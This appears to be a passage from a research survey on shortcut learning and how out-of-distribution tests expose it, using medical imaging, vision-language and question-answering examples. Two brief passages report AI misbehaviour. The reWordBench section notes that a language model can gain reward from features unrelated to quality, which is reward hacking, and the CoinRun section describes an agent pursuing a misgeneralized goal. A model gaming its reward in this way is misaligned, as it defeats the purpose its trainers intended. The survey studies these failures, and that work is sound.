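The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two halves of that set. Within each hospital it was no better than the network trained there alone, so its advantage came from comparisons between hospitals. The AUC measures how often a model scores a patient with pneumonia higher than a patient without it. In nearly three quarters of such pairs in the combined set, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. A rule that ignored the X-rays and gave every Mount Sinai patient a higher score would rank all these pairs correctly. It would also get half credit for the quarter of pairs in which both patients come from the same hospital and so tie. Its AUC would be about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861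 for such a rule.

To use this rule, a network has to recognise the hospital from the X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have removed the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

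A network could even tell images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 images. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. A sanity test of raw pixel values would probably have found it earlier.

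A network can recognise the hospital, but that doesn't prove the pneumonia network did. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues created five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was 5 per cent in every set, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH (%) | AUC on both hospitals together | AUC in Indiana |
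|---|---|---|
| 9.9 / 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 / 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 / 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing a patient's hospital did not help predict the disease, the network did equally well on old and new hospitals. The more it helped, the higher the network scored on the combined hospitals, but its score on Indiana did not improve. This is the study's best evidence because the training sets were designed to differ only in where the sick patients came from.

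The evidence that the shortcut made the network worse in Indiana is weaker. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, and the interval for the lowest score there (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with the one for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819). Networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, although both did worse at the other large hospital.

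The pneumonia network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.815 in Indiana, where chance was 0.5 and knowing which of the two hospitals an image came from was no help. Geirhos and colleagues write that the network made reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all", which is a stronger claim than the results support.

### Later tests on new sources

Combining data from several places can still create the same shortcut. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) worked with data from a Canadian breast screening programme in which only 149 of 5,997 exams were suspicious. They added abnormal images from two other collections to the training data but took all the normal images from the Canadian programme. On an unchanged Canadian test set, the AUC fell from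 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644, depending on which images they added.

A classifier could tell the three collections apart almost perfectly, even though all the images had been preprocessed the same way. In the enlarged training set, every image from another collection was abnormal, so the model could label it correctly by recognizing its source, without learning what abnormal tissue looks like. Recognizing the source didn't help on the Canadian test set. This probably explains much of the drop, but the added images also showed more obvious disease than screening usually finds, which could have made them poor training examples anyway.

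*Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* describes a way to test whether models use the source of an image. The models had to distinguish two types of lung cancer on microscope slides. When the training data included slides of only one type from a particular centre, the models made almost no errors on that type at that centre but more errors on the other type. They had apparently learned to recognise the centre and give its slides the only label they had seen there. However, adding slides of only one type creates a perfect link between centre and label, so the experiment shows that models will use such a link when it exists. It doesn't show that they were using one before.

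A model can also do worse at a new hospital simply because its cutoff for flagging a finding no longer fits. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) took networks trained on NIH X-rays and tested them on another collection, CheXpert. One network's average AUC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but the share of patients with edema, or excess fluid, that it flagged fell from 42.4 to 0.8 per cent. It still ranked patients well for edema, with an AUC above 0.82.

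The experimenters traced the failure to the threshold, the score above which the network reports a finding, which they had tuned on NIH data. If a network scores every patient at the new hospital lower by the same amount, the patients' ranking stays the same, but hardly anyone passes the old threshold. A new threshold based on local patients might fix this. Someone who saw only the fall from 42.4 to 0.8 per cent might wrongly conclude that the network had never learned to recognise edema.

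Performance has also dropped in tests on newer data and different populations. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on the original test set and 0.67 on newer images. In one of the six studies reviewed in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) fell from 94 to 70 per cent when the patients were older, while sensitivity (the share of affected patients correctly flagged) hardly changed.

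Scores can also rise on outside data. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* found AUCs 5 to 11 per cent higher on outside images, because human readers agreed more often about what those images showed. Clearer labels can therefore raise a score enough to hide a loss caused by a shortcut.

One new source is therefore weak evidence in either direction. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* describes a model trained to recognise depression from brain scans, with a different one of 17 sites left out each time. Accuracy was 63 per cent at one of the omitted sites and 88 per cent at another, so a team that tested at only one of them would have got a very different impression of the model depending on which it chose. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches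 for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8 per cent of the studies it covered tested on outside data. New sources can also share the original shortcut, in which case the test will miss it.

### Three conditions for a good test

Geirhos and colleagues propose that a good OOD test should have a clear shift in the data and a well-defined intended solution, and should be hard enough that most current models struggle with it.

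To check for a shift, they suggest training a classifier to tell the old data from the new. The network that recognised hospitals did this for the pneumonia study. But a shift can be detectable without exposing a shortcut. Photographs from a new camera may be easy to recognise by their colours, but if the cows in them still stand on grass, p hasn't changed and the background shortcut will still work.

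A well-defined solution is hard to guarantee. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two hospitals used stricter labels. The same image could therefore have had different labels at different hospitals, which would lower a model's score even if the model used no shortcut.

The requirement that most current models struggle with the test is the most doubtful of the three. Geirhos and colleagues defend it on the practical grounds that time is limited and most possible OOD tests would be uninteresting. They add that tests must change as models improve. This is reasonable advice for researchers who want a benchmark that will lead to better methods, but less suitable for a team deciding whether to release a model.

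Suppose every current model classified cows and sheep by shape. They would all score 90 per cent on the test set with p = 0.5, so the test would fail the requirement that current models do poorly on it. It would still detect a later model that relied on the background, because that model would score 50 per cent. A pass can also be useful. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* tested a lung cancer model on slides from three scanners and found AUCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884, which would help a hospital planning to replace its scanner.

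Examples chosen because models fail on them are more likely to have wrong labels or to be hard for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. The models used to choose them will also score badly on them by design, much as GPT-5.1 did on what was left of the microscopy benchmark.

D'Amour and colleagues instead check whether a stress test separates models that have the same in-distribution score. Harder pictures could lower every model's score by the same amount, so this check avoids mistaking a harder test for a more revealing one. But separation can't be a requirement either, because all the models may share a shortcut. When Hu and colleagues reversed the link between colour and label in pictures of handwritten digits, all five networks they tested scored below 1 per cent, so the test exposed a serious fault in every network while barely separating them.

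A better check is to run the test on a model known to use the shortcut. For the cows and sheep, the testers could cut the animals out of the training photographs and train a classifier on the backgrounds alone. If this classifier scores about as well on the new test set as on the ordinary one, the test can't detect the background shortcut, even if other models do badly on it.

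## Test sets built around a suspected shortcut

Testers need to identify a suspect cue before they can build examples where it no longer predicts the right answer. The training data are an easy place to start looking, because a shortcut relies on a cue that predicts the label there.

### Labels that metadata can predict

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays, 3 per cent of which showed a fracture. They also recorded five facts about each patient, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner used and whether the order was marked as a priority. A model given only the hospital facts known when the X-ray was taken predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for a model given only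 the X-ray.

A model can use a cue only if it can detect that cue in its input. Badgeley and colleagues therefore trained models to predict each of the 19 facts from the X-ray, and all the models did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner and 0.79 for the priority marking.

This made the 19 facts plausible shortcuts, but it didn't show that the fracture model used them. To find out, the team built test sets in which the patients without fractures resembled those with fractures in more and more respects.

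| Facts matched | AUC of the X-ray model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient facts | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital facts | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model did no better than guessing (the 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.46 to 0.58). Matching could also have made the task harder, for instance by selecting healthy hips that look more like broken ones. However, another group's hip fracture model had an AUC of 0.99 both before and after matching, so matching doesn't lower every model's performance. That model was tested on a different dataset, which had fewer variables to match.

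### Errors in subgroups

Testers can sort an existing model's errors by subgroup. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with many features of each face. The labels show that hair colour and sex are correlated in the training pictures, so low accuracy on people who break this pattern suggests that the model relies on it.

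Splitting the data by every pair of 19 yes-or-no attributes gives 684 groups, and the model will do badly on a few of them by chance, especially the small ones. Testing the weak groups on a second sample of data can show which weaknesses are real.

For pictures with labelled objects, a program can propose suspects. Madras and Zemel, in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021), reason that an object C is a tempting cue for an object Y if it often appears with Y and is easier to detect. They use size as a stand-in for ease and calculate

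A(C, Y) = E[area(C) − area(Y) | Y is present],

where each area is a share of the picture and an absent object has an area of zero. If cows cover 15 per cent of the average picture that contains a cow, and grass covers 40 per cent of it, A is 0.25. Madras and Zemel treat anything above 0.05 as a context cue. Their method pairs cars with roads, bowls with dining tables and cows with grass.

### Heat maps and their sanity checks

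A heat map, or saliency map, colours each pixel by its influence on the model's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient of a class's score with respect to each pixel. If the map for "cow" highlights the grass, the model may be using the background as a shortcut.

The map is useful only if it depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is simply (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. They proposed two checks for neural networks:

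- Replace the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compare the new maps with the old.
- Train a second network on shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of the original network.

The maps should change in both cases. A method that only traced the edges in a picture would fail, even though its maps might look sensible. The 2018 experiments found that the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the weights or the training data, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

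Comparing saliency maps from a trained and an untrained network is a sanity test in the strict sense, but the result can depend on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. In a picture with a single object, both networks may respond mainly to that object, which would make their maps similar even if the saliency method isn't faulty.

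A method that passes can still be bad at finding shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training pictures of one class. They then added the cue to pictures the model assigned to other classes. They classed the model as using the shortcut if more than 85 per cent of these pictures moved to the planted class, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent moved, for any class and any cue.

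On hand X-rays that contained the tag, the maps of models with the shortcut resembled an ideal map, which marks only the tag. Their similarity scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across the four methods tested, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal models still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model uses it. If the tester looks only at X-rays without the tag, no map can highlight it. The methods worked poorly for the blurred background even when the experimenters knew about it.

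Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For a classifier with a planted shortcut, people who saw only predictions gave a median rating of 4. Those who also saw explanations, but were not warned about possible shortcuts, gave a median of 3, the midpoint of the scale. The median fell to 2 only for people who were warned and used TCAV, a method that measures the influence of a concept the user names.

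Heat maps currently seem better suited to checking for a suspected shortcut than to finding an unknown one, although *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues advise testers to choose inputs that contain the suspected cue and to generate explanations for the class that the cue points to.

### Splitting existing data

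Testers who suspect a particular shortcut can often check for it with test data they already have. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) did this in *Think Twice* for models that answer questions by copying a phrase from a passage. One suspected shortcut was to choose a phrase close to words from the question. For each test question, a short program counted the words in the passage between the right answer and the nearest question word. The team then used a threshold on that distance to split the questions into a group where the shortcut worked well and a group where it worked badly, and scored the models on both.

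To allow for chance, they drew 800 questions from each half, scored the model on them and repeated this 100 times. They took the range that contained the middle 95 per cent of scores for each half and measured the distance between the two ranges:

gap = max(0, L₁ − U₂, L₂ − U₁),

where L and U are the lower and upper ends of each range. If a model scores between 83 and 87 per cent when the answer is near a question word and between 72 and 78 per cent when it is far away, the gap is 5 points, although the averages differ by about 10.

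Mikula and colleagues tested seven suspected shortcuts. Using the large version of RoBERTa instead of the base version reduced the average gap by 1.2 points. Of the three training methods they tried that were meant to remove a shortcut, only the simplest consistently narrowed the gap. It repeats training examples from the smaller group until the two groups are the same size.

The two halves contain different questions, so one may be harder. The team therefore compared each model's gap between the halves with the gap for human annotators. Answer length was the only one of the seven features with a considerable human gap. People did worse when the right answer was long, probably because it is harder to say exactly where a long answer begins and ends.

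The gap can shrink without the model improving. If a model's scores on the two halves change from 90 and 70 per cent to 75 and 70, the gap falls from 20 points to 5, but neither score has risen. Mikula and colleagues therefore also report the score on the worse half. They searched for the threshold with the largest gap and call their result a lower bound, since the search might have missed a larger gap. However, choosing the largest of many noisy gaps tends to overstate its size, so it would be safer to pick the threshold on one set of questions and measure the gap on another.

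The choice of split also depends on what the designer thinks the shortcut is. Madras and Zemel call a picture a hard positive if it contains the object without its usual context, and a hard negative if it contains the context without the object. A picture of the inside of an aeroplane is a hard positive under their area measure because no sky is visible. A second measure, based on the pictures' captions, instead selected an aeroplane in an unusual scene with plenty of sky. Models did worse on the hard pictures for nearly all of the 171 kinds of object. The published benchmark keeps the 12 with the largest differences, so its results overstate the effect for a typical object.

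Splits can test only for shortcuts that someone has already described. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues used splits to judge other OOD test sets, but could find only three documented shortcuts for natural language inference.

### Editing one factor at a time

Testers can also compare a model's answers to two versions of the same question. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Artzi and colleagues asked experts to make small edits to test examples, usually ones that changed the right answer. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises follow the same idea. CheckList's invariance tests instead use edits that leave the right answer unchanged. A useful measure is the share of examples for which the model gets every version right. A model that is right on 80 per cent of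 the originals and 80 per cent of the edited versions could get both right for as few as 60 per cent of the examples.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *MVI-Bench*, applied matched pairs to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Each of their 624 pairs has a normal picture, a similar picture with a misleading cue, and one multiple-choice question for both. At least one wrong option fits the misleading cue. For example, a mirror may make it look as if a room contains more objects than it does. They measure

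sensitivity = |accuracy on normal − accuracy on misleading| / accuracy on normal.

The table shows some of the results for 18 models and for people, in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy on misleading pictures | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 63.8 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.8 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 58.2 | 31.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| Molmo-7B | 37.7 | 48.7 |
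| People | 98.2 | 1.6 |

Newer models have replaced most of these. The human scores show that the misleading pictures have clear answers, but not that every model error came from a shortcut. Judging depth or seeing through a partial obstruction may just be difficult for these models. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a GPT-4.1 description of each picture, its accuracy on misleading pictures rose from 46.0 to 53.9 per cent. Its own descriptions made no difference. So at least some of the errors came from not seeing the picture well.

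Sensitivity alone can mislead. A model that guesses among four options scores about 25 per cent on both kinds of picture, so its sensitivity is about zero, the best possible score. Chen and colleagues also removed many of the pairs that two small models had answered correctly in both versions, which affects the scores.

An edit can also change more than its author intended. In MVI-Bench, 76 per cent of the normal pictures were made by editing, usually to remove the misleading cue, while 81 per cent of the misleading ones are natural photographs. Traces of editing could therefore affect the comparison. Showing models some pictures with an equally large but irrelevant edit would test for this.

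In about 4 per cent of cases, a model was right on the misleading picture but wrong on the normal one. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly counted two books in a misleading picture, but it had apparently mistaken two overlapping books for one and a receipt for the other. Its answer changed when Chen and colleagues covered the receipt. It also answered "two" for the matching normal picture, which contained one book. A comparison of average accuracies would have counted the first answer as a success on the harder picture.

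### Irrelevant and reworded text

The same method works on text if the edit leaves the right answer unchanged. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems. A model was more than twice as likely to answer wrongly when the problem included a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives.

The doubling is less alarming if the original error rate was low, since it could mean a rise from only 2 to 4 per cent. The experimenters also used a cheaper model to search for sentences that caused errors before trying them on stronger models. The result therefore shows that such sentences exist and affect more than one model, but it doesn't measure the effect of an average irrelevant remark.

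Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built *reWordBench* to test reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. In the usual test, a reward model scores a better and a worse answer to the same question, and its accuracy is how often it scores the better one higher. Wu and colleagues changed the wording or format of the inputs in ways that should not affect which answer is better. Leading reward models became substantially less accurate, and some fell well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

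Accuracy below 50 per cent is more informative than accuracy near it, because changes that merely confused the reward model would push it towards guessing. To do worse than guessing, it must respond consistently to the new wording. This matters in training because a language model earns reward for whatever raises its score, including features unrelated to quality. Wu and colleagues roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one difficult group of questions by training a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases. The training also helped with other kinds of change.

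### Setting two cues against each other

In a matched pair, the tester changes one cue and leaves the rest alone. Another option is to build a single example in which two cues point to different answers. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They counted how often the answer matched the shape and how often it matched the texture, then calculated

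shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of about 96 per cent, while ResNet-50 had one of about 22 per cent.

The formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue. If a network answers "cat" for 20 of 100 such pictures, "elephant" for 30 and something else for 50, its shape bias is 40 per cent, but the calculation leaves out half of its answers. Testers should report that share too. The pictures also have no objectively right answer, since texture would be the better cue for sorting materials. And a network that prefers texture when the cues conflict may still recognise shapes when texture is missing.

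McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models for natural language inference were comparing words instead of meanings. A model might predict that the premise implies the hypothesis whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Their test set, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which this rule gives the wrong answer. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". Models that did well on ordinary test data, including BERT, did very poorly on such pairs.

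HANS also contains pairs on which the shortcut gives the right answer. Without them, a model that always answered "not entailed" would get a perfect score. HANS builds its sentences from templates, which makes the words easy to control but can introduce unusual grammar. A model trained on few examples of a construction may fail because it can't parse the sentence rather than because it relies on the shortcut. Testing the model on pairs that have the same construction, but on which the shortcut gives the right answer, can help to distinguish these causes, although a model that relies on the shortcut will also get those pairs right.

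### Planting and reversing a correlation

Testers who train their own models can create the shortcut themselves. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) does this with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The model has to say whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so even a model that recognises every digit is right only 75 per cent of the time. Colour predicts the label 90 per cent of the time in one part of the training data and 80 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent of the time in the test data.

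A model that uses only colour scores 90 and 80 per cent on the two parts of the training data, which averages 85 per cent if the parts are equally large, and 10 per cent on the test. A model that uses only shape scores about 75 per cent on both the training and test data. The colour model's three scores average 60 per cent, which looks respectable. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) warn in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* that such averages can hide the worst case, and they also report the lowest score.

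A full reversal can mislead developers who use the test to choose between models. A model that learned to associate each colour with the opposite label would score 90 per cent, more than the shape model, while relying on colour as heavily as before. Another test set in which colour and label are unrelated would reveal this, because the colour rule would score only 50 per cent on it.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds are over water and 95 per cent of the landbirds are over land. The team divided the pictures into four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background, and reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four accuracies. The smallest group, waterbirds over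 land, has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. On test data with the same proportions, a model could misclassify every waterbird over land and still score 98.8 per cent overall.

Worst-group accuracy can miss a shortcut that the testers did not consider when they defined the groups. A model that relied on the colour of the sky could be equally accurate in all four groups and fail on a grey day. If the smallest group has few test examples, its score will also be noisy, and the lowest of several noisy scores tends to underestimate the true worst-group accuracy.

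Planting a cue in the training data gives researchers a known answer to check against, so Adebayo and colleagues used one to judge heat maps. This shows what a training method will learn from a particular cue, but it doesn't show what an existing model learned from its own data. Yang and colleagues add that the approach works poorly for large vision-language models, because they have already been trained on vast, varied datasets that nobody has labelled for possible cues.

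### SpuriVerse

Yang and colleagues therefore started from errors. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 questions about pictures from four existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then narrowed these down in three steps:

1. GPT-4o examined its own errors, attributed 1,717 of them to a misleading association and named the likely cue. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these.
2. For each accepted question, the team generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same right answer. For example, a person in sunny weather might hold an umbrella in one set but not in the other.
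3. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max on both sets and kept a question if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one model by 30 percentage points or more.

This left 124 patterns. Each has the original question and the ten generated pictures with the cue, for a total of 1,364 test items. In the two largest categories, models were distracted by the most prominent object in the picture or by an object that usually accompanies the wrong answer.

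The last step is a real experiment, but a lenient one. Suppose a cue had no effect and each of the three models independently got half the pictures right. With only ten pictures, at least one model would still show a gap of 30 points about a third of the time. Since 64 per cent of the questions passed, luck is unlikely to explain most of them, but some of the 124 patterns may not be real. Retesting the patterns on new pictures would remove many of the false ones.

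Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the resulting test set. On the original questions, the models scored between 15.3 and 37.9 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for guessing. These low scores overstate the models' weakness, because GPT-4o had got every question wrong. On the generated pictures, the models scored between 23.4 and 51.5 per cent. They scored between 64.0 and 85.5 per cent on ordinary questions drawn at random from the four benchmarks, but those questions differ from the others in more than the cue. The pairs of generated pictures allow a fairer comparison.

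Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16.1 to 25.0 per cent but did not help the other two models tested. A prompt that warned about misleading features raised GPT-4o's score to 41.9 per cent.

Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) had a much larger effect. The team trained two models on some of the patterns and tested them on others. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, averaged over five ways of dividing the patterns.

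| Further training | Llama, original questions | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, original questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Original questions | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated pictures with the cue | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

The test patterns were new to the models, so the models hadn't simply learned that umbrellas don't mean rain. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene, and that ordinary accuracy fell because some of it had come from shortcuts.

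The models may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer rather than to use the whole scene, because the most obvious answer was wrong in every generated training picture. This would also raise the scores on SpuriVerse and lower them on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The pictures without the cue could be used to distinguish the two explanations. A model that had learned to use the whole scene would still answer "sunny" when the umbrella was gone, while one that had learned to avoid the obvious answer would now do worse.

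### Moving the coin

A shortcut can affect which goal an agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles. The agent learned by trial and error, with a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so trying to get the coin and trying to reach the end led to the same behaviour and the same reward.

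The experimenters then put the coin in other places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it often missed the reward by running past the coin to the end of the level.

A drop in reward could not have shown this, because an agent that fell into a pit would also miss the coin. Testers need to record separately how often the agent takes the coin, how often it reaches the end without it and how often it dies. The first count can still overstate how often the agent seeks the coin, since an agent heading for the end may pick up a coin on its way by accident. Placing some coins off that route makes the count more reliable.

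The experiment rules out a general habit of seeking the coin, but it doesn't fully identify what the agent learned instead. Its behaviour fits both "keep moving right" and "reach the wall at the end", and distinguishing them would require levels that end somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in a small percentage of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

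## Why a good out-of-distribution score can hide a shortcut

An OOD test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut leads to wrong answers on the new data and the reported score reflects those errors. When either condition fails, the model gets a good score and nobody has a reason to look further.

### New data with the same shortcut

Researchers often use an existing dataset for the same task as their OOD test. For example, they train many question-answering models on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, and test them on others such as TriviaQA and NewsQA. Štefánik and colleagues investigated whether the models that rely least on shortcuts score highest on these tests. They ranked ten models by their accuracy on each of five OOD datasets, then by their reliance on five known shortcuts. To measure reliance, they split SQuAD's held-out questions by whether a shortcut could solve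 them, as Mikula and colleagues had done, and calculated how much lower each model's accuracy was on the questions the shortcut couldn't solve.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.70 means that the rankings agree on about 85 per cent of the pairs. A τ of 0.09 means that they agree on about 55 per cent, which is little better than tossing a coin.

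| Test set | τ with the ranking by all five shortcuts | τ with the ranking by one shortcut (choosing phrases near question words) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 or 0.87 | 0.78 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 or 0.78 | 0.82 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 0.29 |

TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA matched the shortcut ranking slightly better than the ordinary SQuAD test did, but with only ten models, the gap between 0.70 and 0.81 is a difference of two or three pairs of models. SearchQA and NaturalQuestions matched the ranking far worse than the ordinary test did. Štefánik and colleagues give two different values for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA.

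The model with the highest score on NaturalQuestions was a version of T5. Its accuracy fell by an average of 4.65 per cent when a shortcut was unavailable, compared with 3.61 per cent for the model that relied least on shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues say the T5 model depended 23 per cent more on shortcuts, although these two figures give 29 per cent. Most of the difference comes from answer length, the one feature for which Mikula and colleagues found that people also did considerably worse on the harder half. Without answer length, the averages are 2.06 and 1.76 per cent. SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also did badly on the single shortcut in the table, so their poor showing doesn't depend on answer length.

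To find out whether the OOD datasets contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD, the team trained a new model on each dataset and measured its reliance on those shortcuts in the same way. Accuracy fell by 15.28 per cent for the model trained on TriviaQA and 16.21 per cent for the one trained on SearchQA, compared with 3.17 per cent for the one trained on SQuAD. For the other three models, it fell by between 2.79 and 3.22 per cent. All five OOD datasets therefore seem to contain some of SQuAD's shortcuts, so a model can score higher on the OOD test by relying on them.

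Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation. Models learned the shortcuts strongly from TriviaQA, yet it was the best dataset for ranking models. They learned them no more strongly from NaturalQuestions than from SQuAD, yet NaturalQuestions was the worst. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format matters. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions passages contain references, so scores on these datasets may mainly reflect how well a model handles such features.

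Image models can have the same problem. ImageNet networks that rely more on texture than on shape could do well on photographs from a new source, because an elephant's skin has much the same texture in those photographs. Line drawings would be a better test, since they remove most of the texture. OOD tests are still worth using. TriviaQA alone matched the shortcut ranking better than the average over all five OOD datasets did (0.76), so choosing one suitable dataset may be more useful than adding several unsuitable ones.

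### Accuracy on the line

In many benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line, because the models fall close to a straight line when one accuracy is plotted against the other. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, use a definition from earlier work. It requires a number a and a small tolerance ε such that every model f satisfies

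|Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f))| ≤ ε.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, so a rise from 98 to 99 per cent becomes about eleven times as large as a rise from 50 to 51.

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually also do better on new data. Many researchers have concluded from this that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, because if models gained in-distribution accuracy by using shortcuts that fail elsewhere, one would expect the more accurate models to do worse on new data.

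But a line can slope upwards even when all the extra accuracy comes from a shortcut. Suppose three classifiers tell cows from sheep, and the background points to the right animal in 95 per cent of the ordinary test photographs and 85 per cent of the new ones. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Ordinary test | New test | Conflicting photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only shape | 90 | 90 | 90 |
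| Uses the background a little | 93.1 | 91.2 | 75 |
| Uses the background a lot | 96.1 | 92.3 | 60 |

The scores on the ordinary and new tests rise together, while accuracy on the conflicting photographs falls. A tester with background labels could see this at once, but most datasets don't have such labels.

### Searching for the hidden failures

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to find such examples without labels for the cue. It has four steps:

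1. Train a large and varied collection of models on the in-distribution data. The experiments used between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset.
2. Measure each model's in-distribution accuracy, and record which of the OOD examples it gets right.
3. Choose a number S, and search for S OOD examples on which the models' accuracy has the most negative correlation with their in-distribution accuracy.
4. Recalculate the correlation using models that played no part in the search.

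There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The search therefore gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

corr(acc_ID, acc_s) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²,

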